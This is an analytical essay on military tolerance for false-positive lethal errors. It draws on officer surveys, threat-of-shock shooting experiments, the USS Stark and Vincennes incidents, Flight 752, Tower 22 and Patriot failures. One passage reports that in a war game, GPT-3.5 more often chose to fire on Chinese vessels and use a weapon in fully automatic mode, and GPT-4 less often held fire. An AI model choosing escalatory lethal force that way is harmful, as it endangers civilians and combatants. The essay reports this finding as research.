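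One officer was willing to accept civilian deaths if the weapon saved at least as many American soldiers. In the firing formula, this means giving a civilian's death the same weight as a soldier's. This is the closest the survey comes to varying the balance between false positives and missed threats, but it never separates them, because a weapon with low "precision" might attack the wrong people, miss the right ones, or do both.

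Whether a rival such as China had adopted the technology made no detectable difference to officers' trust in it. This is some evidence against the idea that competition makes officers more forgiving of machines, but trust here means expecting a machine to perform reliably, and an officer can use a weapon without expecting that. Lushenko (2023) warned in an earlier article, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, that officers may approve such weapons even when they don't trust them. Fear of falling behind could therefore make officers more willing to approve these weapons without changing their trust in them.

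The survey also kept the type of war constant, so it cannot show whether officers would accept more errors in a war they were losing. Lushenko recommends that future studies vary the type of conflict and notes that a questionnaire does not reproduce the anxiety and sleep loss of a real crisis.

People's accounts of their own scepticism may be unreliable too. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of ethical military decisions, participants often questioned a robot adviser's moral understanding, and none mentioned following it blindly. Participants in the drone simulation, however, deferred to a robot most of the time. The tasks were different, but it would be unwise to predict officers' behaviour from what they write about trust.

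### Shooting under threat

Participants in these studies were not in danger. In other experiments, participants decided whether to shoot while under threat of pain, and some researchers tested whether the threat lowered participants' threshold for shooting or made them worse at telling friend from enemy.

In *Shoot or don't shoot?* (2012), 36 police officers faced video suspects who either fired a gun or surrendered. When a cannon could fire small plastic bullets at the officers, they responded faster to armed suspects but also shot more of those who were surrendering. The paper reports a bias towards shooting and no change in the officers' gaze, which suggests that they looked at the same things but acted on less information. If the cannon fired only when armed suspects did, as the set-up suggests, this bias was a sensible way to avoid pain, because officers were hurt only when they failed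 to shoot an armed suspect.

Hashemi, Gladwin and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Dynamics of Shooting Decisions and the Switch from Freeze to Fight*, came closer to making the two errors equally bad. Their participants, 54 police recruits and 22 civilians, had to shoot an opponent who drew a gun and spare one who drew a phone. In the threatening rounds, either mistake brought an electric shock. Threat made both groups faster and more accurate when they had to shoot, but the recruits also shot more opponents holding phones. The civilians showed no clear increase, but their group was small. A lower threshold for shooting would produce more correct shots and more mistaken ones. The shocks do not fully explain the recruits' results, because they punished both errors, but they also punished slow shots, which gave people a reason to hurry.

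In *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues (2024) had 79 male US soldiers distinguish friendly from enemy figures by their camouflage in virtual reality. Mistakes brought a shock in one session and a harmless vibration in the other. Under threat of shock, the soldiers fired sooner and felt less confident, but their threshold for firing and their ability to tell the sides apart did not measurably change. The threat was mild, since the soldiers had helped choose the strength of the shock and their reported anxiety stayed low. Each session also included only 15 shooting decisions.

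Unclear targets had a much larger effect than the shock. When the researchers blended the two camouflage patterns, the soldiers became worse at telling them apart and more willing to shoot. The share of friendly figures they mistakenly shot rose from about 12 to 27 percent with the shock, and from 11 to 29 percent without it. The average rates suggest that the soldiers went from somewhat reluctant to shoot to roughly neutral. Poor information may therefore raise false positives both by making targets harder to identify and by making people more willing to shoot, even if they are not especially afraid.

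Cantelon and colleagues report that earlier military experiments found more mistaken shots under threat of shock, although at least one compared the threat with no feedback rather than with a harmless signal. Many participants in one of these experiments said they had shot at everyone to improve their chances of not being "shot" themselves.

Two experiments that did not involve shooting also found that threat did not shift the threshold. In *Acute threat enhances perceptual sensitivity without affecting the decision criterion*, threat of shock made people slightly better at detecting targets. Their threshold was much lower when targets were common than when they were rare, as the firing formula recommends, but the threat did not change it. In *The effect of anxiety and its interplay with social cues*, participants judged whether behaviour was aggressive. They reported far more anxiety under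 threat of shock, but their threshold and accuracy did not change. Their threshold did fall when a bystander looked frightened or surprised. Soldiers may likewise respond more to the alarm of people around them than to their own alarm.

The evidence therefore better supports a shift towards shooting than a general loss of the ability to tell targets from non-targets, but mainly where people had to shoot quickly and a late or missed shot could get them hurt. Asking people what they would do may not reveal this shift. In *Effects of threat on police officers' shooting behavior*, officers facing an approaching attacker fired earlier when the attacker carried an electric knife instead of a plastic one. The effect disappeared when officers only had to say when they would fire. Their estimates of the attacker's distance were the same with either knife.

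### Losses, teams and institutions

None of these experiments varied battlefield losses. The death of a friend the day before could change a soldier's anger, estimate of the danger and judgment of how harmful a mistake would be, and a shock after a mistake does not resemble that experience. Researchers could tell participants that their simulated unit had just lost people and vary the number, but ethical limits will probably keep them from getting much closer to real losses.

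In more realistic scenarios, training may be less helpful than the cadet study suggests. In *A Reasonable Officer*, 28 percent of police participants made at least one lethal-force error, and 25 of about 122 shot a bystander who had quickly pointed a phone at them. Officers with more training had higher odds of a different error, shooting a person who held a knife but threatened only self-harm. The researchers did not assign the training at random, so it may not have caused the errors. Still, training people to shoot quickly could plausibly have a different effect from teaching them about the limits of AI.

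An armed force can behave differently from the people in it, because headquarters controls how freely a frightened crew may fire. Experiments on individuals leave out that control, the arguments among staff, and the careers that depend on the result.

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues put 214 national security experts into 48 teams advising an American president in a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. Each team recommended rules of engagement for a new AI-enabled weapon after learning whether its accuracy was high or low and whether its crew was well or poorly trained. Neither fact had a detectable effect on the teams' recommendations. With only 48 teams, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, but it is still worrying that a fact as basic as the weapon's accuracy did not clearly change the rules they recommended.

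In the second part of the game, the weapon misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia. The teams' responses then depended on whether China was trying to escalate. Every team faced the same accident, so the game does not show how losses affect tolerance. Every human team also had the same priorities from the president: American lives first, the carrier group second and avoiding escalation third. Lamparth and colleagues removed these priorities only in separate games played by older language models. With the priorities, GPT-3.5 more often chose to fire on Chinese vessels and to use the weapon in fully automatic mode, and GPT-4 less often chose to hold fire.

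## How rules of engagement loosen under threat

Unlike that war game, the US Navy's experience in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988 lets us compare real conduct before and after an attack. One of its ships failed to stop an attack, the Navy pressed its captains to defend themselves sooner, and less than fourteen months later another ship in the same waters shot down an airliner. People often describe the failure to stop the attack as the cause of the airliner's destruction, and the evidence supports part of that account.

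### USS Stark, May 1987

In 1987 Iran and Iraq were at war and were attacking each other's oil trade, including neutral ships. On the evening of 17 May an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at USS Stark, an American frigate on patrol in international waters, killing 37 sailors. Iraq apologised; its pilot had apparently mistaken the ship for an Iranian one.

The crew had plenty of warning. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's inquiry report, which the US Navy (2018) released with large parts blacked out, shows that Stark's captain heard about the aircraft almost an hour before the attack and that the ship's radar picked it up at 8:58 p.m. At 9:03 a radar operator asked the tactical action officer, who was running the control room, for permission to radio a standard warning. The officer replied, "No, wait." Two minutes later the fighter turned straight towards the ship from 32.5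 nautical miles away, and nobody in the control room noticed. It fired its first missile at 9:07. Stark sent its first warning at 9:08, at about the time the pilot fired again, and the first missile hit at 9:09. Stark never fired its weapons. One of the sailors who operated them had gone to the toilet, the weapons officer's console was empty, and the gun meant to shoot down missiles was on standby.

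The rules of engagement did not require any of this restraint. They gave a captain the right and the responsibility to take all possible measures to protect the ship, set out a series of warnings for unidentified aircraft, and stated: "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." Sharp concluded that they were enough for Stark to defend itself without taking the first hit. An essay on the attack from the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional association for naval officers, quotes his criticism that the captain "failed to provide combat-oriented leadership" and that the control-room team's readiness for air attack had "disintegrated".

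The essay gives more weight to what the crew expected. Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 similar missions in nine months and hit 40 ships without attacking an American warship. Iraq was practically an ally, and the American command in the Gulf worried more about mines and political incidents than about air attack. Given that base rate, an approaching Iraqi fighter was very unlikely to be hostile, so the officer who said "wait" had some reason to think it harmless.

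He had less reason to leave the ship unprepared. Three days earlier, another Iraqi Mirage had come within 39 miles of the destroyer USS Coontz. The crew asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship side-on to aim its weapons at the aircraft, put a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. The pilot did not turn towards the ship, and the crew did not have to fire. Under the same rules that Stark was using, they had guarded against a missed threat without increasing the risk of a false positive.

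### What changed afterwards

The day after the attack, the White House announced a higher state of alert. Its statement (Reagan Library, 1987) warned that American ships would fire on Iranian or Iraqi aircraft flying in a pattern that indicated hostile intent, unless the pilots gave adequate notice of what they were doing. Admiral Bernsen, the naval commander in the Gulf, soon told reporters that his ships were on heightened alert but that the rules of engagement had not changed, according to The Press' *U.S. Navy begins inquiry into Stark incident* (1987). By 12 June, when Sharp signed his report, the Navy had modified the rules.

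Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later said the revision "clarified" commanders' authority to act when someone showed hostile intent. He said it emphasised that they did not have to wait to be shot at before acting and had an unambiguous responsibility to protect their units and people. In September 1987, a notice warned pilots that aircraft that ignored a warship's radio calls or flew threateningly might be at risk.

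The change in the text looks small because a captain could already fire first under the old rules. What a captain could expect from the Navy changed more, and other captains in the Gulf could hardly have missed it. A Navy review recommended courts-martial for the Stark's captain and tactical action officer. Both accepted reprimands and left the service instead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*. The captain retired at a lower rank and stood to lose about $100,000 in retirement pay.

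An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1987) complained that attackers had hit more than 200 ships in the Gulf before Washington changed its rules. This suggests that American deaths influenced the change more than the general level of danger did. But the attack on the Stark was also new evidence of the danger to American ships, since it showed that an Iraqi pilot could hit one by mistake. Some tightening of defences would have made sense even to a commander unshocked by the losses.

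The rules loosened again in April 1988. After an Iranian mine badly damaged the frigate USS Samuel B. Roberts, American forces attacked two Iranian oil platforms on 18 April and sank or severely damaged three Iranian vessels in the fighting that followed. President Reagan then allowed Navy ships to engage Iranian warships that were attacking neutral merchant ships. Until then, a captain could only manoeuvre aggressively to deter such an attack, according to *The Fog of War* by Cox (2018), who directs the Navy's history office. By early May the Navy was escorting its first convoy since the change was announced, the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported. A senior officer told Stars and Stripes (1988), the American military's newspaper, that Washington had learned to give commanders more freedom, and blamed earlier micromanagement for the confusing orders given to the Marines in Lebanon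 in 1983.

This second change allowed the Navy to defend more ships, but it did not lower the evidence a crew needed before firing at an aircraft. It may still have affected decisions to fire at aircraft, because it made gunfights with Iranian boats more likely, and a captain in a gunfight has less time to identify an approaching aircraft.

### Seven minutes aboard USS Vincennes

USS Vincennes was a cruiser with Aegis, a combat system whose radar and computers can track many aircraft at once. The ship reached the Gulf in May 1988 after a deployment so hurried that it missed two of the usual exercises for the region. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airport, and there were intelligence warnings of an attack around the 4 July holiday.

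On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired toward Vincennes's helicopter. The cruiser and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery closed on the boats and, with permission from the task force commander, opened fire at 9:43. Four minutes later Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus with 290 people aboard, took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. It was 27 minutes late, and its route passed over the fight.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry compared the Aegis data tapes with what the crew remembered (US Department of Defense, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, 1988).

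| Time | What the tapes recorded | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 9:47 | Aircraft 47 miles away, replying only with a code that airliners use | Labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 9:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | Sent the first radio warning |
| 9:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, same code | Reported a military code and a "possible F-14" |
| 9:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Told the task force commander they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away; one officer suggested it was an airliner |
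| 9:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Captain held fire |
| 9:53 | 14 miles, 12,000 feet | Reported that it was descending |
| 9:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet, 385 knots | Fired two missiles; one operator recalled 7,800 feet, 445 knots and descending |

The aircraft climbed the whole way, inside its assigned air corridor. The missiles hit it at 13,500 feet, eight miles from the ship, and killed everyone aboard.

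The report of a military code probably came from a real signal. In IFF equipment of the time, Mode II was for military aircraft, while both airliners and military aircraft could reply in Mode III. The operator had to manually move the area the equipment was querying, and left it near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. Radio signals were travelling unusually far that day, so a military aircraft on the ground could have answered. The code received was one that Iranian F-14s had used.

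The reports of a descent are harder to explain. They came mainly from a petty officer who passed information around the control room, and whose own display should have shown the aircraft climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which someone who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts the data to fit. Fogarty also thought listeners might have mistaken falling ranges for falling altitudes. The figure of 7,800 feet was accurate for a later moment, when the wrecked aircraft was dropping towards the sea.

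The captain, William Rogers, had a senior officer beside him to advise on air threats. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, pointed out that the adviser could have seen that the aircraft was climbing by glancing at the console in front of him. The adviser said he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable and had no reason to doubt.

These facts don't quite fit Kahn and colleagues' account of a crew rejecting a correct identification. Crowe noted that Aegis could not identify aircraft types and that nobody had ever advertised that it could. Its data showed a civilian-type code and a steady climb, from which a person could have inferred that the aircraft was an airliner. The crew members who passed on the wrong information seem to have believed it came from their equipment.

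Rogers learned of the possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before deciding to fire. He spent most of that time concentrating on the gunboats. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed, so the ship made a hard turn at 30 knots to bring the other to bear, and books and loose equipment fell around the control room. An Iranian patrol plane to the west was well placed to guide an attacker. Even so, Rogers did not use his permission to fire at 20 miles, partly because the ship had detected no radar emissions from the supposed fighter. He waited about a minute and a half longer, until the aircraft was inside the 13-mile range of a missile that Iran was known to possess.

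### What the official judgement accepted

Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, that nobody had been negligent, and that the rules of engagement should stay as they were. Crowe agreed and concluded that Rogers "did what his nation expected of him".

Crowe argued that none of the crew's errors had been critical. An attacker could send a civilian code or no code, and could fly down an airliner's corridor, since corridors covered more than half the Gulf. An aircraft at 13,000 feet could still dive and attack within the next nine miles, even if it had been climbing. Without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified, assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe wrote that Rogers had every right to connect it with the gunboats until someone proved otherwise, and that no such proof came.

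On this reasoning, Flight 655 could have done very little to save itself. It was already sending the right code, flying in the right corridor and climbing. It could still have answered the radio, but Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy after take-off to be listening to the distress frequency. He also found the Navy's warnings ambiguous because they did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for. Cox counts seven warnings on the military distress frequency, three on the civilian one and none on the frequencies that air traffic controllers used. Silence was therefore weak evidence of hostility. A ship that fires on an approaching aircraft because it stays silent will sometimes kill airline passengers, and Crowe defended the decision to fire knowing that it had done so.

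His judgement applied to a ship in the middle of a fight. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf had challenged 150 aircraft without shooting down an airliner. But challenges could also endanger aircraft. On 8 June, a British Airways flight nearly collided with another civilian aircraft after obeying a warship's instruction to turn.

Other officials disagreed with Crowe about how much the errors mattered. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal", and Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone. If they were right, the shootdown was largely a failure to read the instruments, and it is weaker evidence of how many false positives the Navy would accept. Crowe meant his account as a defence of the crew, but it is more worrying than theirs because it implies that a crew that made no mistakes would probably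 have killed the same 290 people. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci took a view similar to Crowe's and spoke of a "sense of inexorability".

Nobody lost a career over the downing of the Iranian jet. Crist had issued the air-warfare adviser a letter of censure, but Carlucci withdrew it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. Rogers received the Legion of Merit at the end of his tour. The comparison with Stark is not exact, because Stark's officers had left their ship unready, while Rogers had to choose between two terrible risks in a few minutes. But an officer comparing the cases would see that a missed threat had ended two careers and a false positive none. This can shift the cost ratio in the firing formula, whatever the written rules require.

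The Pentagon tried to make the mistake less likely. Fogarty recommended research on stress, a way to show altitude on the ship's large screens, and exercises in which some target drones would fly like airliners. These measures would help crews tell airliners from military aircraft without changing the firing threshold. He also wanted to inform Iran that American forces would presume aircraft crossing the Gulf to or from Iran to be harmless only above 25,000 feet, with exceptions for small aircraft and helicopters that announced themselves. This would have kept the threshold low and relied on airlines to adapt. Crist rejected the proposal because the international civil aviation body was already dealing with the matter.

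*Rules of Engagement*, a reference article, blames ambiguous rules for the shootdown, while Fogarty concluded that Rogers had chosen the correct rules and applied them properly. The published inquiry redacts nearly all of the rules' text, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. If Crowe described the post-Stark revision accurately, however, the revised rules made it fairly clear which error a captain should worry about most.

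### How much Stark explains

Fogarty listed the Stark attack among the reasons for Rogers's decision and mentioned "the thought of the Stark incident" again when discussing the human side of the decision. Stark does not appear in the published version of Rogers's own list of the signs that persuaded him, but censors removed one of the list's 16 entries. It is plausible that the attack influenced Rogers, but the investigators may have inferred this.

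The best available comparison is the frigate USS Sides, which was about 18 miles away, under the same rules and with the same knowledge of Stark. Its captain, David Carlson, decided that the aircraft was not a threat because it would not pass close to Sides, it was sending out no fighter radar signals, and F-14s had little ability to attack ships. He assumed that Vincennes had better information, so he kept his assessment to himself. Looser rules therefore did not lead every captain to the same conclusion. But Sides was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not heading for it, so wrongly judging the aircraft harmless would have put Carlson's ship at less risk than Rogers's.

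Expectation can produce this kind of error without any change in the rules. A later article from the U.S. Naval Institute compares the Vincennes with an incident in 1939, when British Spitfire pilots who expected to meet German fighters shot down British Hurricanes. The crew of the Vincennes had some reason to expect a military aircraft. Of the 150 challenges that ships issued in the previous month, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. But those figures cover only the aircraft that ships chose to challenge. At least 1,775 airline flights passed through one of the region's control centres in a single week that July, and Bandar Abbas had ten civilian departures scheduled for the day of the shootdown. Anyone who judged an unknown aircraft by past challenges would have greatly overestimated the chance that it was hostile.

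The ship's displays made this worse. The large screens Rogers was watching could not show altitude. They also drew the airliner's corridor as a single line, although it was 20 miles wide, so an aircraft three or four miles from the centre appeared to have strayed.

Cox offers another explanation for the false descent. Aegis first tracked the airliner as number 4474, then changed it to 4131. By the time Rogers asked about 4474, Cox writes, the computer had given that number to an American jet descending over the Gulf of Oman, and the crew read out that jet's details. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up between ships over number 4131, but that does not obviously rule out Rogers having asked about the old number. Fogarty's own timeline shows a crew member briefly selecting 4474 at 9:52, when it belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots, very close to the 445 knots the operator remembered.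 Cox's explanation may therefore account for the wrong speed, but the petty officer's repeated reports would still need explaining.

The strongest criticism of Rogers concerns what he did before the airliner took off. According to Cox, he handled his ship aggressively, lobbied for a more active role and left his assigned station that morning until the squadron commander overruled him, but according to the official report, the squadron commander sent the ship north. After the helicopter came under fire, Rogers crossed into Iranian territorial waters against standing orders, and the task force commander did not know this when he gave permission to shoot. Cox thinks the shots at the helicopter were probably a warning. The Pentagon left the crossing out of the public version of the inquiry, and Crowe, who had told reporters that the ship was in international waters, later admitted that this was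 wrong. Some other Navy officers believed that Rogers had caused his own predicament.

Whether Rogers's decision was reasonable depends on how far back the judgment goes. From 9:47 onwards, he had a few minutes and bad information, and he was in a real fight. Half an hour earlier he had more choices, and a ship that stayed out of Iranian waters might have had time to check an altitude. Crowe started from the situation Rogers was already in and held Iran responsible for the surface fight. An inquiry that judges only the last few minutes will tend to excuse false positives in war, because by then the commander has few safe options left.

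The attack on the Stark probably had little to do with the crew's belief that they were looking at an F-14. The stray signal, the displays, the stress and the recent fighting with Iran explain that well enough. The attack more likely influenced Rogers's later decision about what to do with an aircraft he could not identify. The rules of 1986 would also have let him fire, but he would have had less reason to think the Navy wanted him to. The fighting of April 1988 would have pushed any captain toward firing too, so the attack on the Stark does not fully explain even this decision.

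### Flight 752 and Tower 22

Iran's air defences shot down an airliner in similar circumstances on 8 January 2020. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq in retaliation for the killing of General Qasem Soleimani, and its crews were waiting for the American response. Civilian flights continued. A Revolutionary Guard missile crew near Tehran fired twice at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after take-off, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran's civil aviation authority reported in 2021 that the crew had moved their missile system without realigning it properly, which left its bearings wrong by 107 degrees and made the airliner seem to be coming from a different direction. The operator failed to reach the command centre and fired without the approval that procedures required.

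If this account is right, the written rule stayed strict while the operator's own threshold for firing fell. The crew expected an attack at any moment, and that was enough without a recent attack like the one on the Stark. But Iran's government had an obvious interest in blaming the operator. A Canadian government team found no evidence of a deliberate plot but still held senior officials responsible, in part for leaving the airspace open. An Iranian court later sentenced the crew's commander to 13 years in prison, a far harsher response than any by the US Navy after the Vincennes. Punishing a commander, however, does little to address the decision to let airliners fly past nervous missile crews.

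The attack on Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, shows how easily a force could draw the wrong lesson from a loss. On 28 January 2024, an Iran-backed militia's drone killed three American soldiers there. Officials first suggested that the defenders might have mistaken it for an American drone returning at about the same time. That would have been a missed threat much like Stark's, and a good reason to fire sooner at unidentified drones. But press accounts of an early military assessment soon reported that the drone had probably flown too low for the outpost to detect, and that the outpost had jamming equipment but no weapon suited to shooting drones down. The United States responded with air strikes on militias in Iraq and Syria and announced no looser rule for firing. If the later explanation is right, such a rule would have put American drones at greater risk without stopping the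 one that killed the soldiers.

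## The Patriot missile system from 1991 to 2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army believed that Patriot had destroyed most of the Iraqi missiles it engaged and had hit no friendly aircraft. The claim about missiles was badly exaggerated, and Patriot had avoided hitting friendly aircraft more because of strict orders than because its computer was accurate. The Army nevertheless trained its crews to trust the computer, and in 2003 Patriot shot down two friendly jets.

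### An automatic mode designed for nuclear war

An engineer at Patriot's main contractor once told Hawley that the logic of the system's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system for intercepting nuclear missiles that the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once a person gave the go-ahead, Safeguard's computer ran most of the battle. That was reasonable for a weapon meant to stop the first wave of a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Letting a warhead through would have been catastrophic, and there was little friendly traffic at that height to hit by mistake, so the firing formula would have given a very low threshold.

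Patriot operates at much lower altitudes, in crowded airspace where a computer is far more likely to misidentify objects. Hawley worked on studies of the system from the late 1970s until the Army fielded it in 1984, and they supported the case against using automatic mode on aircraft. Some people in the Army wanted to make it the normal mode, but under the original guidance units were not supposed to use it. The mode stayed in the system because it was already available and might help in some Cold War emergencies.

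When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Patriot could not yet intercept Iraq's extended-range Scud, a ballistic missile that flew faster than the Soviet missiles Patriot was designed to stop. In *Operation Desert Storm*, testimony for Congress's auditing agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), Davis (1992) said that the Army and its contractor changed the software in less than a week. The Army had three of its more capable interceptors in stock when Iraq invaded, and about 600 in the Gulf region by the end of January 1991.

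Crews switched to automatic mode to fight the Scuds. Setting the old guidance aside was probably right, because it dated from when Patriot's targets were aircraft, which give a crew more time to decide. But this exception became the model for later use of Patriot, largely because it seemed to have worked so well.

### How well Patriot did against the Scuds

On 15 February 1991 President George H. W. Bush visited the factory that made Patriot and announced that the missile had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds it had engaged, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed*. Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?* reported that General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander in the Gulf, once put the record at 33 out of 33. The Army then lowered its estimate several times. By 1992 it believed that Patriot had destroyed as many as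 52 percent of the Scuds, but it was highly confident about only 25 percent of the warheads, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* (1992). That September, GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of a destroyed target in about 9 percent of engagements.

The original figures came partly from the weapon's own computer. Patriot interceptors of that period exploded near their targets instead of hitting them, and the computer recorded a "probable kill" if one exploded close to where it had calculated the target to be. An interceptor could explode at up to six times the distance from which it was likely to destroy a warhead, and the computer would still record a probable kill. Evidence from the ground was not much better. One Army laboratory assumed that Patriot had destroyed a warhead in the air unless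 somebody found damage below, although some units never looked for any. Davis found several cases in which operators reported destroying more warheads than there were missiles.

Charles Zraket, a former president of the research organisation MITRE, defended Patriot before the House Committee on Government Operations. A Scud warhead carried 500 to 600 pounds of explosive, enough to demolish most houses, so he took the lack of such damage as evidence that the warheads had not exploded. The committee was not convinced. Many of the warheads that the Army claimed to have destroyed had landed in the desert, the sea or thinly populated areas, and some Scuds that nobody had fired at also broke up and failed to explode. The true success rate is unknown and may have been higher than 9 percent, but nobody had good evidence for the near-perfect record that the Army and the public believed in during the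 war.

Patriot also produced many false positives. The committee found that at least 45 percent of the 158 interceptors Patriot fired went after debris or false targets. Scuds tended to break up on the way down, and the system could not reliably tell a warhead from a piece of fuel tank. The Army knew about the problem, since one of the wartime software changes aimed to reduce false targets, but it left their frequency out of its later assessment of Patriot's performance. Because these errors wasted interceptors but killed no one, they were easy to overlook.

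Misidentified aircraft would have mattered much more if crews had been free to fire at them, but under the weapons hold of 1991 an error would seldom lead to a launch. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls, which he attributes to misidentification in automatic mode. Because a battery on weapons hold could still fire in self-defence, the absence of fratricide was some evidence in the system's favour. But it was weak evidence about what would happen in a war with more friendly aircraft and fewer Scuds.

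### The missed Scud at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit an Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery guarding the air base there did not fire because its radar was searching the wrong part of the sky. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to how the computer handled time.

When the radar detected something that might be a Scud, the computer predicted where the object would be next and searched only the range gate, a limited area around that point. Finding the object there confirmed that it was a Scud. The prediction depended on the time since the computer had started, which an internal clock counted in tenths of a second. To use this count with the missile's speed, the computer had to convert it to a number with only 24 bits of precision, which introduced a tiny error that grew with every hour of operation.

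After 8 hours the clock was off by less than three hundredths of a second, but a Scud moved so fast that this shifted the range gate by 55 metres. After about 20 hours the gate was off by 137 metres, enough for the system to lose track of the missile. The battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours, so its clock was off by a third of a second and its range gate by 687 metres.

Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the error to zero. Israeli forces, which recorded data from their own Patriots, had alerted the Army on 11 February to the shift they found after 8 hours of operation. American commanders had chosen not to use recorders because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. The Army released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February it warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The Army had designed Patriot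 to move every few hours, so officials assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. They did not use the Israeli data to work out the 20-hour limit. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

A lower firing threshold would not have saved the soldiers, because the battery had no track to fire at. The Army had not knowingly accepted the risk of missing a Scud, because officials did not realise how long crews were running their batteries. The crew needed an instruction to restart the system every few hours. If the Army had studied the case closely, it might have concluded that crews must know exactly how their equipment fails, but Patriot crews seldom received that kind of information over the next twelve years.

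### What the Army learned between the wars

After 1991 the Army assigned less experienced crews to Patriot and gave them less training. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes a culture of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment and soldiers to each other.) Crews counted as ready for combat if they passed the rote drills that the board of inquiry later criticised.

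The Army had evidence that this trust was misplaced. In a series of operational tests, Patriot's computer misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully solve the problem, and training and operating procedures did not include the warnings about it. Developers assumed that crews would catch the computer's mistakes, but nobody tested whether they could. The encrypted IFF system had also performed badly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board wrote in 2005 that it "remains puzzled" that this had never led to a proper fix.

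Hawley gave his own warning in 1992, while working on automation at Fort Bliss, home of the Army's air defence school. He had read the research on how people supervise machines and concluded that the Army would run into trouble if it kept using Patriot in automatic mode. He argued this to the people who developed the system and its training, "but got nowhere", and made his case in an unpublished paper. After the 2003 shootdowns, a technical specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

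Most of this account comes from Hawley himself. The Army published his paper only in 2005, as *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), and that version may differ from what he wrote in 1992. But an Army research institute published his *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense Command* (Hawley, 1994), so he was clearly working on the subject long before the shootdowns. The test results also support him, regardless of what the 1992 paper said.

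A Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy F/A-18 pilot, on 2 April 2003. UPI (2003) reported that he had named avoiding Patriot missiles among his main concerns in his last email home.

### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

In the 2003 invasion, Patriot crews were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. That exception led to the first shootdown, three days into the war.

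Two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning at night from a mission over Iraq to their base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot battery that tracked the second jet was protecting ground troops. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. The missing equipment may also be why it had not received the codes for an unencrypted IFF check that all coalition aircraft used. The battery could run the encrypted check, but the Tornado's transponder was almost certainly not working. The inquiry thought the most likely cause was a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit.

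As the Tornado began descending towards the base, its flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The Patriot crew's display showed a missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query, received no answer and fired. The interceptor hit the jet at about 18,000 feet and killed both people aboard.

The software's description of an anti-radiation missile was very broad because it covered the many types available worldwide. The British inquiry thought it should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. In effect, the software had a low firing threshold before the battery reached Kuwait. The lack of a reply to a query was already one of the features the computer used to recognise hostile missiles, so a Patriot crew that treated the Tornado's silence as further confirmation was counting the same evidence twice.

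The Ministry of Defence wrote that the crew had about a minute to decide, while Hawley gives less than 10 seconds. The two figures may cover different parts of the sequence. The inquiry believed that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have relabelled the Tornado because its path was changing. But a crew that delays firing at a real anti-radiation missile may die, and the Army had trained this crew to fire early. The training covered generic threats but included little on recognising false alarms.

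*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that American investigators found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense," had followed the existing rules and had not been negligent. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules but listed the rules among the causes. The British finding is more useful. If a fully trained crew can obey every rule and still shoot down a friendly jet making a routine approach to its own base, the institution had set its tolerance for such errors too high, whether or not anyone intended to.

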